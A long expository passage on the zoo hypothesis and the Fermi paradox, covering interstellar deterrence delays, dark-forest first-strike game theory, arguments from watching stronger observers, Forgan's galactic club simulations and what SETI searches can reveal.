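Between neighbours on Earth, the delay *D* is short and δᴰ is close to 1. In space, neither news of a violation nor the punishment can travel faster than light, so *D* in years is at least twice the distance in light years. In *MAD with Aliens?* (2013), a study of interstellar deterrence, Korhonen estimated that a million civilizations spread evenly through the Galaxy would be about 200 light years apart on average. The minimum delay would then be about 400 years. With 100,000 civilizations it would be almost 900 years, and for an enforcer 10,000 light years away it would be 20,000 years.

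The table shows the largest gain that the threat can deter, measured in years' worth of punishment.

| Discount factor per year | *D* = 400 years | *D* = 2,000 years | *D* = 20,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.8 | 0.0000002 | practically zero |
| 0.999 | 670 | 135 | 0.000002 |
| 0.9999 | 9,600 | 8,200 | 1,350 |

An annual discount factor of 0.99 is fairly patient by human standards, but if punishment is delayed by 2,000 years, even endless punishment counts for no more than about six seconds of punishment today. Beings with a discount factor of 0.9999 would still take seriously a threat of punishment delayed by 20,000 years. Deterrence therefore depends on how patient aliens are, which nobody knows.

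A distant punishment deters a civilization only if it is patient and expects to still exist when the punishment arrives. Crawford's illustrative lifetime of 1,000 years implies roughly a 0.1 percent chance of ending in any given year. That risk caps the annual discount factor δ at about 0.999, even for beings who care about the future as much as the present, so a punishment 20,000 years away has almost no deterrent effect.

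A crowded galaxy helps enforcement under the formula because the police are nearer, but it also has more potential violators, which lowers *p*ᴺ. A sparse galaxy has few violators, but they could break the rule and go extinct before the police arrived. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) likewise treats the finite speed of light as a difficulty for any coordinated avoidance of contact.

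Someone must also be willing to punish violations. Sending a fleet takes a lot of resources, and by the time it arrives, the violation is long past and the people responsible are probably dead. The usual solution in repeated games is for everyone to punish those who fail to punish, but this threat is subject to the same delay.

Guards stationed near the reserve would avoid most of these problems. Korhonen remarks that civilizations about a billion years old would have had time to place automated sentinels in most star systems. A sentinel in the Solar System could stop an arriving ship even if the ship's owners cared little about losses 20,000 years away, though a radio message would be harder to stop. With sentinels, one civilization could maintain the zoo without others' agreement if it got here early, wanted the planet left alone, and built machines that would stay loyal and strong enough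 for billions of years. Forgan also thought that any galaxy-wide rule was most likely imposed.

### The dark forest

Policing requires that civilizations can know about one another and still live together. On the dark forest view, they stay silent because they fear that a stronger one will destroy them. The name comes from Liu Cixin's 2008 novel *The Dark Forest*, in which civilizations are like armed hunters creeping through a forest. Liu's characters assume that survival is every civilization's primary need, and that civilizations keep expanding while the amount of matter in the universe stays the same.

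Two further ideas turn these assumptions into a reason to kill. The first is what Liu calls the "chain of suspicion", in which neither civilization can tell whether the other is peaceful or what the other believes about it. The second is the "technological explosion", in which a backward civilization overtakes an advanced one in very little time by cosmic standards. Together they remove the protection that weakness normally gives. A planet of farmers is harmless today, but it may be a rival by the time a second expedition arrives, and it will never be easier to destroy than it is now.

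Reiss and Feng (2025), in *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox*, imagine a civilization with an extreme form of this worry. It lives on ships moving so close to the speed of light that time on board passes 10,000 times more slowly than outside. Its members could cross the Galaxy within a lifetime. But all of human civilization, from the first farms to the first rockets, would fit into about one year on board, and ships at such speeds are easy to destroy. Reiss and Feng regard the combination of vulnerable ships and fast-rising enemies as a strong motive for dark forest behaviour. This motive applies only to a civilization that has chosen to live this way.

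The fear works through what political theorists call the Hobbesian trap, after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in which each side attacks because it fears that the other will. Suppose two civilizations have found each other, and each values peace at 10, a successful surprise attack at 8, a war in which both strike at 3, and being struck while holding back at 0. Both prefer peace to conquest, so only fear would make them strike. If *x* is the probability that the other side holds back, then holding back is worth 10*x* on average and striking is worth 8*x* + 3(1 − *x*). Holding back is better only if *x* is above 0.6. A civilization therefore strikes if it has no idea what the other will do and puts the odds at one half. It also knows that the other side is making the same calculation, which lowers *x* further. Game theorists call striking the risk-dominant choice here, although mutual peace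 would be better for both.

### Published models of the first strike

Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018), in *A Game of Stars*, applied the trap to active SETI, the practice of sending messages to the stars. Their main premise, taken from the philosophy of language, is that the meaning of an utterance depends on how people use it in a context. Anyone learning an unknown language therefore has to interact with its speakers and watch what they do, which is not possible through radio signals that take centuries to answer. Two civilizations could exchange messages and still be unable to reassure each other, and fear would push them towards the risk-dominant strategy. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis conclude that contact is an underestimated threat to human survival and that spreading the location of another civilization would be dangerous.

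In *First Attack, Final Offensive*, a comparison of sixteen treatments of the decision to strike, Dam (2026) reports that some analysts extended a two-player model of the Cold War to first contact by informal argument. They also allowed that the conclusion that we ought to attack first "might be premature". Reassurance may not need language. If a neighbour could have destroyed us a thousand years ago and did not, that is some evidence about its intentions, even if we never decode any of its messages.

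In a more formal model by Otto Kuusela and Debraj Roy, rising power has a similar effect. As Dam summarizes it, a strong civilization may attack first if it expects another to surpass it and is unsure what the other will do then. Selfish civilizations in the model always end up at war. But the model removes most of what makes interstellar war difficult, because it assumes that everyone knows where everyone else is, that attacks land instantly at any distance, and that a weaker target is completely destroyed. Simulations by Kwan Hong Tan, which let civilizations enter and leave a galaxy, produced a dark forest only under some conditions.

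Noemi Navarro and Jean-Christophe Pereau considered a discovered planet that any of *N* hidden civilizations could destroy anonymously. They face a volunteer's dilemma, because all of them want the planet destroyed but each would rather another civilization did it. Let *v* be what each civilization gains from the planet's destruction and *c* what it loses by attacking. A civilization is indifferent between attacking and waiting only if the chance that nobody else attacks equals *c*/*v*. As *N* grows, the planet's chance of survival therefore approaches *c*/*v*, and the chance that at least one civilization attacks approaches 1 − *c*/*v*. This corrects the *p*ᴺ estimate, because *p*, the chance that any one civilization refrains from attacking, rises with *N* here. A planet could survive among a million enemies if each left the attack to the others, although its chances would be poor if *c*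 were small relative to *v*.

Hiding may not be the best response to danger either. *Game of active search for extraterrestrial intelligence* models civilizations that want either to talk to us or to exploit us, and finds that the best policy is to signal at random, with a frequency roughly inversely proportional to the risk. That frequency can be extremely low, but the paper still treats the result as support for active SETI because there are so many stars to signal to. The result therefore does not predict complete silence.

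Korhonen's study is the most detailed case against the first strike. Korhonen grants that the danger is real. At a tenth of the speed of light, each tonne of an interstellar probe carries energy equal to about 0.1 gigatons of TNT, roughly twice the yield of the largest nuclear weapon ever exploded. Any civilization that can send such probes can therefore threaten a planet. Korhonen compares the temptation to strike early with American debates in the 1950s. In 1954 a study group of the Joint Chiefs of Staff suggested to President Eisenhower that the United States deliberately start a war before the Soviet Union had enough thermonuclear weapons to be a menace. The United States did not do so, partly because nobody could guarantee that every Soviet weapon would be destroyed.

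Korhonen assumes that civilizations weigh risks and benefits, that no attack or defence is completely reliable, that peaceful intentions are hard to verify and that nothing travels faster than light. To escape punishment, an interstellar attacker must correctly identify every important target, hit them all, permanently destroy the victim's ability to retaliate, and face no third party willing to strike it. If it is 95 percent sure of each, the chance of punishment is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5 percent. At 90 percent, it is 34 percent.

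Survivors are a particular problem for an attacker who wants lasting safety. Korhonen estimates that 5,000 of them, growing by 1 percent a year, could repopulate the Earth in little more than 700 years. At that rate it would take about 1,400 years, which is still a short time for such an attacker.

The 95 percent figure is an assumption, and multiplying the four numbers treats them as independent. The formula also leaves out the risk of doing nothing. An attacker that saw a 30 percent chance of its neighbour one day destroying it might accept an 18.5 percent chance of being punished for striking first. The result therefore shows that a first strike is risky, but not that it is always a bad choice.

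More importantly for the zoo hypothesis, retaliation protects only those who can retaliate, and Earth could not for nearly all its history. For this case, Korhonen also assumes that a civilization with no reason to fear its neighbour has little to gain by destroying it. A species able to live in starships could get its materials from asteroids and gas giants without fighting anyone for them. This seems plausible for a single planet, but it does not cover a civilization that wants every planet.

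Earth's survival is also a problem for the dark forest hypothesis. Hunters who could detect life from afar have had billions of years to find it on Earth, and Korhonen calls waiting until the victim has developed technology "a deeply flawed strategy". Perhaps they watch only for radio signals, in which case their attack may be on its way. Or perhaps they destroyed most living planets, and we are here to wonder about it only because they missed ours. But the simplest explanation is that no such hunters are nearby.

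Jebari and Asker (2024) make a related argument in *Saved by the Dark Forest*. If we discovered a civilization nearby, there would probably be many more that we had not seen. Something must then be keeping them from attacking us, so we would have no need to strike first. Jebari and Asker do not identify what that is. Their argument has one advantage over inferences from our own survival, which we were bound to observe. The neighbour's survival was not guaranteed, so finding it alive would be evidence that its region of space is not full of hostile civilizations.

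### A possible stronger observer

The third party in Korhonen's formula could protect even a defenceless planet. A civilization that wipes out another shows any witnesses what it is willing to do, and some of them may be far more powerful. Korhonen adds that an advanced civilization worried about hostile neighbours could imitate the signals of a primitive one to see who attacks. Dam also reviews Chao Yu's 2015 revision of Liu's rule. Yu compared the attacker to a hunter who shoots a child in the forest and so alerts better hunters to come looking. He advised civilizations to stay hidden and leave others alone.

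These arguments have a common form. Let *q* be the probability that someone stronger is watching and rewards restraint, either by giving a benefit or by withholding a punishment. Let *S* be how much better the observer would treat a civilization that spared the weak than one that did not. Let *c* be what the civilization would lose by sparing them. A self-interested civilization should spare the weak if *q* · *S* > *c*.

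The argument can work even if *q* is tiny. A civilization that gives up one of its billion planets loses a billionth of what it owns. If a stronger observer could take everything, then *S* is all the civilization owns, and sparing the planet is worthwhile as long as *q* exceeds one in a billion. Few beings could be that sure they were the strongest in the universe. The observer might even be someone running them as a computer simulation, and people have also directed this version of the argument at AI.

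But *c* includes the risk from the natives as well as the value of their planet. If they have a one-in-a-million chance of eventually destroying the civilization, sparing them carries an expected loss of at least a millionth of everything it has, and the required *q* is a thousand times higher. The civilization could lower that risk by watching the natives and intervening if they became dangerous, which gives it a selfish reason to keep something like a zoo.

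Distance affects *S* as it affected punishment, because a reward that arrives in 20,000 years is worth little to an impatient civilization. However, Dam reviews a model of war between two groups, by Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel, in which the promise of outside intervention makes peace easier to sustain even if the intervention is delayed. The groups in that model know that outsiders will come, whereas a civilization in space could only guess whether anyone will.

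### Observers who reward something else

Observers add nothing to *q* if they do not care how others behave or cannot tell restraint from inability. To a distant observer, a civilization that chose not to take a planet might look just like the one in the colonization model that could not reach any farther. If most possible observers are of these kinds, *q* is small, but that alone does not defeat the argument when *c* is tiny.

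Observers with other preferences are a more serious problem. One might reward civilizations that rescue the weak, and would hardly be impressed by a keeper who had watched the Black Death from orbit. Another might value silence and object to any activity near an inhabited planet, kind or cruel. An observer of Liu's sort might reward neighbours for destroying young species before they become dangerous to everybody, and treat sparing them as negligence. The last kind has to go into the calculation with a minus sign. If *q*₁ and *S*₁ describe the observers who reward restraint, and *q*₂ and *S*₂ those who punish it, sparing the weak pays only if

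*q*₁*S*₁ − *q*₂*S*₂ > *c*.

If the two kinds are equally likely and equally powerful, the left side is zero and even the smallest cost determines the choice. This is the "many gods" objection to Pascal's wager. The wager holds that one should believe in God because the possible reward is so large, and the objection is that some other god might punish that belief.

Dam's paper gives this problem a precise form. It considers an agent that wants to survive as long as possible and has found one neighbour. The agent may strike, collaborate or do neither, and agents it has not noticed may respond with help or with an attack. Let *m* be the amount by which the best course beats an alternative if nobody unseen acts, measured in expected periods of survival. Let *a* be the chance of getting through a quiet period and *n* the number of later periods. The best course is then sure to remain better, whatever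 the agent believes about what unseen agents would do, only if the probability that any of them acts is at most

*m* / (*m* + *a*(*n* − 1)).

In Dam's example, the neighbour is a known aggressor that attacks in every later period and nearly always succeeds. Over three periods, striking it gives the agent an expected 2.63 periods of survival, against 1.91 for doing nothing. With *m* = 0.722, *a* = 0.9 and *n* = 2, the threshold is 44.5 percent. Over two hundred later periods, it falls to 3.9 percent. Even the case for striking a proven enemy can therefore fail if there is a modest chance that someone else is out there, particularly for a civilization that plans far ahead. The theorem weakens the case for sparing the neighbour just as much, because it covers every course of action and the threshold is always below one half. Dam doesn't recommend any course of action.

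Unseen agents can make a strike benefit the attacker even if none of them means to reward it. In another of Dam's examples, a strong hunter can attack only once and will attack a particular agent unless a better target appears. If the agent strikes its neighbour, it reveals itself to a weak hunter, which attacks it before the strong hunter does. The strong hunter then thinks the agent may already be gone and goes elsewhere. The agent survives for an expected 4.87 periods out of seven, compared with 1.97 if it had stayed quiet. The example is contrived, but it shows that the possibility of being watched does not by itself favour mercy.

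The argument for sparing therefore needs a reason to think that *q*₁*S*₁ is larger than *q*₂*S*₂. Korhonen offers a partial one, which is that other civilizations have an interest in removing one that commits unprovoked genocide before it turns on them. This applies best to witnesses about as strong as the attacker. A witness so advanced that nobody can hurt it has no such fear. It would need a moral motive or a suspicion that someone stronger was watching it, in which case it might spare the weak for the same reason that it hopes to be spared.

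A whole hierarchy of civilizations could keep the peace in this way, each restrained by fear of those above it. However, this peace depends on what civilizations expect stronger ones to punish, and a different expectation would sustain itself equally well. If every civilization believed that those above it punished anyone who let a potential rival grow, each would have a selfish reason to strike early. Self-interest gives a civilization a reason to follow whichever rule it thinks stronger ones enforce, but it does not determine which rule that is.

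## Computer models of a galaxy-wide agreement

A rule against contact would need much less policing if every civilization learned it early, perhaps from an elder race like the one Brin imagined. Since 2011, a few researchers have used computer models to study whether one civilization's culture could reach all the others in time, given the speed of light and how far apart they arise.

### The first civilization's head start

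Hair (2011), in *Temporal dispersion of the emergence of intelligence*, considered a galaxy in which every civilization follows the lead of the first successful one. Hair's simulation drew each civilization's arrival time from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) and measured the gaps between the earliest arrivals. In Forgan's summary of the result, the first civilization may have the Galaxy to itself for up to 300 million years. It could then be present when each later civilization appeared and guide the newcomer towards a common culture.

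The gap is so long because a bell curve thins out quickly towards its ends. If the arrival times of 10,000 civilizations have a spread (standard deviation) of 1.5 billion years, a new one arises about every 380,000 years near the peak of the curve. But the first precedes the second by about 370 million years on average, and with only 100 civilizations the average is about 540 million. So 300 million years is closer to a typical value than to an upper limit. When Forgan repeated the simulation 10,000 times, the longest gap was about 2 billion years.

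This result depends heavily on the bell curve. Forgan defends the choice with more detailed simulations and with the central limit theorem, by which the sum of many independent random quantities roughly follows a bell curve. The time a planet needs to produce radio telescopes might be such a sum. But the approximation is least reliable at the ends of the curve, where Hair's gap arises. If 10,000 civilizations instead arose evenly over 5 billion years, perhaps because the Galaxy only became safe for life at a certain date, the first would be alone for only about half a million years on average.

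A civilization that lasted a million years would die out hundreds of millions of years before the second one arose, too early to pass on its culture. Hair's bell curve peaks 13 billion years into the history of the universe, so the first of 10,000 civilizations would have arisen roughly 6.5 billion years ago. To greet every newcomer since then, it would have to still exist today or have left machines that carried on its work.

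### Whether a message arrives in time

Hair's simulation covered when civilizations arise but not where. Forgan added their positions in 2011 and defined a quantity, *H*, for each civilization and the next one to arise:

*H* = *c*²(IAT)² − |Δ**r**|².

A civilization "arrives" when it builds its first radio telescope or something equivalent. IAT (inter-arrival time) is the time between the two civilizations' arrivals, |Δ**r**| is the distance between them, and *c* is the speed of light. The formula compares how far light travels in that time with the distance between the civilizations.

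If *H* is positive, signals from the older civilization can reach the younger one before it is able to receive them, so they are already there when it first listens. If *H* is zero, the first signal arrives just as the younger civilization becomes able to receive it. If *H* is negative, the younger civilization has time to form its own views about contact before it hears anything.

Suppose two civilizations are 10 kiloparsecs apart, or about 32,600 light years, and arise 10,000 years apart. Light travels 3.07 kiloparsecs in 10,000 years, so *H* = 3.07² − 10², or about −91 square kiloparsecs. Even a message sent on the older civilization's first day would arrive 22,600 years after the younger one built its radio telescope. If they arose 50,000 years apart, *H* would be 15.33² − 10², or about 135, and the message would arrive 17,400 years before the younger civilization built its telescope.

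Forgan's simplest models place all civilizations in a flat ring between 7 and 9 kiloparsecs from the centre of the Galaxy, roughly where astronomers think conditions best suit complex life. No two points in the ring are more than 18 kiloparsecs apart, a distance light crosses in about 59,000 years. *H* can therefore be negative only for civilizations that arise within 59,000 years of each other, a much shorter time than Hair's gaps.

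Signals may not be enough to pass on a culture. Forgan also gives a version of *H* for visits in person, which replaces *c* with the speed of a spacecraft. At 1 percent of the speed of light, a ship would take 3.3 million years to cross 10 kiloparsecs. At a hundred-thousandth of the speed of light, which Forgan gives as roughly the human record, it would take 3.3 billion years.

### A chain with broken links

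Forgan pictured a shared culture as a chain in which each civilization passes the culture to the next one to arise. A single negative *H* breaks the chain.

The simple models used Hair's five combinations of numbers and spread, and set each civilization's position independently of its arrival time. Forgan ran each model 10,000 times. In all five, *H* averaged close to zero. In the run that Forgan plots, it swings rapidly between positive and negative values, so the chain breaks repeatedly.

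Forgan then used more realistic simulations. Stars had masses, ages and chemical compositions drawn from known distributions, some had planets, and life on those planets developed partly by chance. Arrival time and position were weakly correlated in these galaxies because a star's composition depends on both its age and its distance from the centre. Forgan examined 30 simulated galaxies with strict conditions for complex life (the "Rare Earth" model) and a more crowded set with looser conditions. In the sparse galaxies, the gaps between arrivals reached about 300 million years, yet all 30 had at least one negative *H*. In the crowded ones, gaps were typically under a million years, and *H* was negative almost throughout.

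The sparse-galaxy result is hard to reconcile with the speed of light. A gap of 300 million years is thousands of times longer than light needs to cross the Galaxy, and would make *H* several billion square kiloparsecs. Forgan instead reports values of around 2,000 for the early civilizations, and interprets them as about 50 million years in which one civilization can signal before the next can listen. But the square root of 2,000 is about 45, and light crosses 45 kiloparsecs in about 146,000 years. The figure of 50 million would be roughly right if light took a million years to cross one kiloparsec, about 300 times longer than it really takes. If the simulations contain the same error as the text, they have far too many broken links.

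The table shows how much this could matter for the five simple models. The first two columns are Forgan's settings, and the other two are rough calculations from those settings using the true speed of light.

| Civilizations | Standard deviation of arrival times (million years) | Average time the first is alone (million years) | Expected broken links per galaxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,500 | 540 | 0.06 |
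| 1,000 | 1,500 | 430 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 1,500 | 370 | 600 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 250 | 900 |
| 10,000 | 650 | 160 | 1,300 |

With 10,000 civilizations, hundreds of links would still break, so Forgan's conclusion holds for crowded galaxies. With only 100 civilizations, the chain would stay unbroken in about 94% of galaxies, which is the opposite of what he concluded about sparse galaxies.

A missed contact between two successive civilizations also need not break the agreement, because an older civilization may have reached both. Suppose the 40th and 41st civilizations arise 10,000 years apart on opposite sides of the Galaxy. The 40th cannot teach the 41st in time, but the 39th may be a million years older and have reached them both. Forgan accepts that a long-lived civilization could connect the others in this way, but he considers one improbable because it would have to appear early and last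 extremely long. With so many galaxies, a few would have had such a civilization by chance, and he allows that ours could be one of them.

### One Club or several cliques

In 2016 Forgan replaced the chain with groups. The new model sorts civilizations by arrival time and makes the earliest the leader of the first group. Any other civilization joins the group if the leader's signal could have reached it before it emerged. The earliest civilization left over leads a second group, and the process repeats until every civilization is in a group. A single group would be a Galactic Club, while several would be what Forgan calls "Galactic Cliques".

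Forgan also gave each civilization a limited lifetime, drawn from a second bell curve, and required that two civilizations be able to communicate before either went extinct. He placed the civilizations between 6 and 10 kiloparsecs from the galactic centre, in a disc 2 kiloparsecs thick, and ran each setting 30 times.

In the first set of runs, civilizations lasted 100,000 years on average. When the standard deviation of their arrival times was 100 million years, each civilization formed its own group until there were more than 300 civilizations. When it was 1 million years, the number of groups fell to about three and stayed there once there were more than 1,000 civilizations. That number was uncertain by about one group, so these runs do not quite rule out a single Club.

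Forgan doubts that civilizations would arise so close together in time. Something would have to synchronize evolution on planets thousands of light years apart. Gamma-ray bursts might sterilize many planets at once, so that evolution restarts on all of them together, but the bursts reach no farther than a few kiloparsecs.

Forgan noticed that this result contradicts Hair's, which required civilizations to arrive far apart in time so that the first would have a long time alone. The likely reason is that Hair's first civilization has to survive until the others appear, whereas most of Forgan's die out early. A long head start helps a first civilization that is practically immortal, but if it lasts 100,000 years, others must appear quickly to find it still there.

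Forgan gives different figures for how long civilizations must last for a single Club to form. In a second set of runs, with 500 civilizations, no Club formed unless the average lifetime exceeded about 250,000 years, whatever the spread of arrivals. Exceeding that minimum was not always enough, because widely spread arrivals make a Club harder to form. In the conclusions, Forgan writes that all civilizations must last much longer than 1 million years, and in the abstract, several million on average. These higher figures seem to be a judgement about the model as a whole, though Forgan never explains how they fit with the lower one.

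Simple arithmetic supports the higher figures. If the arrival times of 500 civilizations have a standard deviation of 1 million years, the first and last arrive about 6 million years apart, and a leader that has to welcome the last one must survive for about that long. Three groups also looks too few for the first set of runs. A leader that lasts 100,000 years can reach only civilizations that arise within about 165,000 years of it, even if its last signal takes 65,000 years to cross the zone, so a thousand arrivals over 6 million years should form dozens of groups. Forgan's listed steps for forming groups test only whether a signal could arrive in time, so the runs may not have enforced the lifetime condition strictly. The exact numbers are therefore less reliable than the general finding that short lives and scattered arrivals produce many separate cultures.

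Forgan compares the threshold of 250,000 years with the age of our species. The earliest *Homo sapiens* fossils he cites are about 190,000 years old, and he suggests that if we are typical members of a Galactic Club, we may be about halfway through our existence. But in the model, a civilization's lifetime starts when it can first communicate across space, which humans have been able to do for only about a century.

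Forgan also concludes that a single ancient, long-lived civilization would still fail to unite the Galaxy. This is surprising, because light crosses the zone in about 65,000 years. If one civilization arose that much earlier than all the others and never stopped transmitting, its signals would reach every newcomer in time. Forgan seems to have tested the idea by making lifetimes vary more while keeping the average low. Some civilizations would then last very long, but the first would not necessarily be one of them.

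The groups' locations also make a zoo harder to maintain. In the largest populations, groups stretched across almost the entire zone and overlapped from the start, so members of different groups would often be neighbours. A group that wanted Earth left alone could not count on being far from groups that disagreed.

### Settlement and conquest

Civilizations in Forgan's groups evolve separately and influence one another through signals. If the first one settled other planets, distance would matter much less. Centauri Dreams' *New Models of Galactic Expansion* (2012) describes a model in which ships travel at no more than 1 percent of the speed of light. The civilizations most eager to emigrate advance about 500 light years in 250,000 years and could spread through the Galaxy in less than 50 million years. Under the bell curve, the first civilization has hundreds of millions of years to itself,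 so it could have settlers near every habitable planet before anyone else arose. Its messages to newcomers would then travel a few light years instead of thousands.

However, the settlers might no longer share its culture by then. Lacki (2024), in *Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations*, uses the term "metasociety" for a group of societies with a common history, which may go back to a single world. A galaxy could have no metasocieties, many small ones or one that spans it. Lacki adds that even a population with a single origin may be extremely diverse. Common descent makes a shared rule more likely than in Forgan's models, but the rule would still have to last through millions of years of separation.

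The 200-planet simulations in *Exploring Fermi's Paradox using an Intragalactic Colonization Model* contain no diplomacy. When settlers reach a planet held by another civilization, the two sides fight, and the outcome depends on their numbers and technology. Two civilizations that started at about the same time each ended up with roughly half the galaxy. When one started earlier, it either wiped out the younger one or left it a few planets. In Forgan's model, a single Club is most likely when civilizations arise close together in time, but here similar starting times led to a divided galaxy. A civilization made dominant by its head start could enforce a zoo if it wanted one, but in some of these runs it exterminated its only neighbour.

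Civilizations could also become uniform by merging. *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* presents its network of merged artificial intelligences, which would have no rogue members, as a remedy for the zoo hypothesis's problem with uniformity of motive. But machines that arose on opposite sides of the Galaxy would have to find each other before they could merge, and their signals would travel no faster than anyone else's. Even after merging, one end of the network might wait 100,000 years for an answer from the other, long enough for the two to diverge.

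Negotiation is harder to simulate than timing or war. *What if LLMs Have Different World Views* (2024) uses AI language models to play pacifist, militarist and isolationist civilizations that communicate with a delay. The researchers choose each civilization's ideology, so the simulation can show how given attitudes might interact, but not how many real civilizations would want to leave others alone.

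### Lives long enough for a Club

Other recent models test whether the silence needs explaining. *Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026) finds that it does not if civilizations last between about 5,000 and 100,000 years. Several could then exist one after another, or even overlap, without lasting long enough to detect or visit each other. By Forgan's figures, a single Club could not form at such lifetimes either. Contact becomes likely enough for its absence to be puzzling only if civilizations last longer, and a Club then also has some chance of forming. A Club could therefore explain the silence in roughly the cases where it needs explaining, although this does not mean that one exists.

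Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, calculate the probability of contact from the rates at which life arises, evolves, dies out or reaches a space age. They conclude that if Earth's evolutionary timeline is typical, we should probably expect no contact. Their model does not test whether civilizations could agree on a rule, but if they are right, we have less reason to suppose that such a rule exists.

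*H* also leaves out the limited range of signals, so a positive *H* means that a message could arrive in time, but not that anyone could detect it. According to *Monte Carlo estimation of the probability of causal contacts between communicating civilisations* (2020), current technology could detect a signal from Earth only within a few parsecs, even if we aimed it. A leader trying to reach a newcomer 10 kiloparsecs away would need a signal millions of times stronger, or a network of relays.

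### Teaching a rule without breaking it

The way culture spreads in Forgan's models fits poorly with the zoo hypothesis. In the models, a newcomer joins a group because the group's signals are already arriving when the newcomer builds its first radio telescope. Humans have had radio telescopes since the 1930s and have found no such signal. If a Club taught its rule this way, we would probably have heard from it, which would have ended the zoo. A Club that hides from newcomers has to teach them the rule later, but before they can break it.

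Waiting makes the timing easier. In the worked case, the message arrived 22,600 years after the younger civilization's first radio telescope. If that civilization needed another 30,000 years to build starships, the message would still arrive in time to stop it from visiting anyone, but too late to stop it from transmitting. But the Club would need to know when each newcomer was ready. News from 10,000 light years away is 10,000 years old when it arrives, so the Club would need sentinels near every inhabited planet, with authority to act on their own.

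The models also treat a civilization as converted if the message reaches it early and as independent otherwise. Real newcomers might reject a rule they heard early or accept one they heard late. Forgan states that the 2016 model describes only the initial state. Cliques might later negotiate a common policy, or one might impose its own on the rest. A clique might also abandon a treaty as new members brought in other ideas. A million-year negotiation would be short compared with the billions of years that Earth has had life, but Earth would have no protection from the dissenters until the negotiation succeeded.

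A local keeper with sentinels would not need the whole Galaxy to agree. If 500 civilizations were spread through Forgan's zone, only about five would be within 1 kiloparsec of us, a distance that light crosses in about 3,300 years. An older civilization near Earth could reach each of the others in time unless the two arose within a few thousand years of each other. It would then need the sentinels mainly to guard against visitors from farther away. Neither of Forgan's models tests a local keeper, so their results do not count against one.

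## What searches of space can and cannot show

Computer models help to show what kind of zoo could work, but we could learn whether one exists only by observation. Ball's hypothesis is hard to confirm this way because it predicts that we will observe nothing.

### Silence and the odds

Bayes' rule shows how much silence should matter. The odds between two hypotheses after a search equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of the result's probability under each hypothesis. If someone thinks an empty Galaxy is three times as likely as a hidden zoo, the odds remain 3 to 1 after any number of failed searches, because silence is certain under both hypotheses and the ratio is therefore 1.

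Silence does count against a third hypothesis, that the Galaxy contains many civilizations that are not hiding. The table uses invented figures.

| Hypothesis | Probability before the search | Chance of silence if true | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty Galaxy | 30% | 100% | 58% |
| Hidden zoo | 10% | 100% | 19% |
| Many civilizations, not hiding | 60% | 20% | 23% |

The probability of the zoo hypothesis almost doubles, so its supporters are right that each failed search supports it. But the probability of an empty Galaxy rises by the same factor, so it remains three times as likely as the zoo hypothesis.

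To distinguish the two hypotheses, astronomers need an observation that is more likely under one than the other. If even careful keepers had a 20 percent chance of being detected by a search that found nothing, the odds against their existence would rise from 3 to 1 to 3.75 to 1. A search is therefore more informative when the keepers are more likely to give themselves away.

### The zoo hypothesis or nothing

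Crawford and Schulze-Makuch (2024), in *Is the apparent absence of extraterrestrial technological civilizations*, arrived at the same two hypotheses by rejecting the others, for reasons summarized by Centauri Dreams. Like Hart, they consider interstellar flight feasible. Short lifetimes would explain the silence only if every civilization were short-lived. In some models, regions of the Galaxy go unvisited for the four billion years that Earth has had life. Crawford and Schulze-Makuch consider this mathematically valid but implausible.

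They answer explanations based on alien temperament with a statistical argument. Tendencies to self-destruct or to colonize must vary between civilizations, so the more civilizations there have been, the more of them should be strongly expansionist. We see none that are, which is not surprising if there have only ever been a few civilizations.

An argument by elimination depends on every rejection being sound, and the rejection of short lifetimes is open to dispute. *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) retains short lifetimes as a third answer, alongside the zoo and an empty Galaxy, with the caveat that all civilizations must be short-lived. That would be a remarkable coincidence among ten billion civilizations but not among a few dozen. The third answer is therefore most plausible when civilizations are rare, but in that case it is hard to distinguish from an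 empty Galaxy.

The statistical argument also works against the zoo hypothesis, which requires all civilizations to share a motive for leaving Earth alone. Centauri Dreams' *Can the ‘Zoo Hypothesis’ Be Saved?* (2024) describes two possible answers that Crawford and Schulze-Makuch consider. One is Ronald Bracewell's idea of a "pre-emptive" civilization that arose early and imposed its rules on later ones. The other is Amri Wandel's suggestion that watchers interested only in technological societies would need to hide for a few thousand years at most. Wandel's suggestion doesn't explain why nobody settled Earth during the billions of years before it had a technological society.

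By June 2026, the uniformity problem had led Crawford to suspect that at least one step from chemistry to technology is very improbable. A zoo run by a single civilization avoids the uniformity problem. *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* describes cases in which only one civilization's zone of control would include Earth.

The two co-authors disagree about which alternative is true. In *After all of this time searching for aliens* (2024), a news article about their paper, Crawford says it is more likely that nobody is there, while Schulze-Makuch thinks the zoo is more likely. Schulze-Makuch appeals partly to the Copernican principle, and cannot believe that humans are such a rare species. *Oumuamua Is Not a Probe Sent to our Solar System* used the same principle against the zoo hypothesis, so the principle does little to settle the matter.

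### Signals and waste heat

In Crawford's example with the Drake equation, only about 1,000 of the ten billion civilizations that ever arose still exist. A search for signals can find only those 1,000 (ignoring signals still on their way from extinct civilizations), whereas a search for durable remains could in principle find any of the ten billion.

Most radio searches use very narrow channels, on the assumption that an alien signal will be faint. Zuckerman (2026), in *Broadband Searches for Extraterrestrial Technological Intelligence*, argues that a nearby civilization that wanted contact would make its signal strong. It would first use large space telescopes to find planets with life, oceans and continents. About 200,000 old, single, Sun-like stars lie within 650 light years. Zuckerman guesses that only about 600 of them would have planets worth signalling to, few enough that the civilization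 could aim a separate transmitter at each. A 60-megawatt beam would look about ten times as bright as the Crab Nebula, one of the brightest radio sources in the sky, even to an ordinary survey with broad channels.

Ordinary radio surveys have covered almost the whole sky and reported no such source at a nearby old Sun-like star, but they cover only frequencies around 1 gigahertz and from 2 to 4 gigahertz. Most of the radio band remains unexplored, and even less of the infrared has been searched. A century of optical observations may already rule out visible-light lasers, but nobody has done the analysis.

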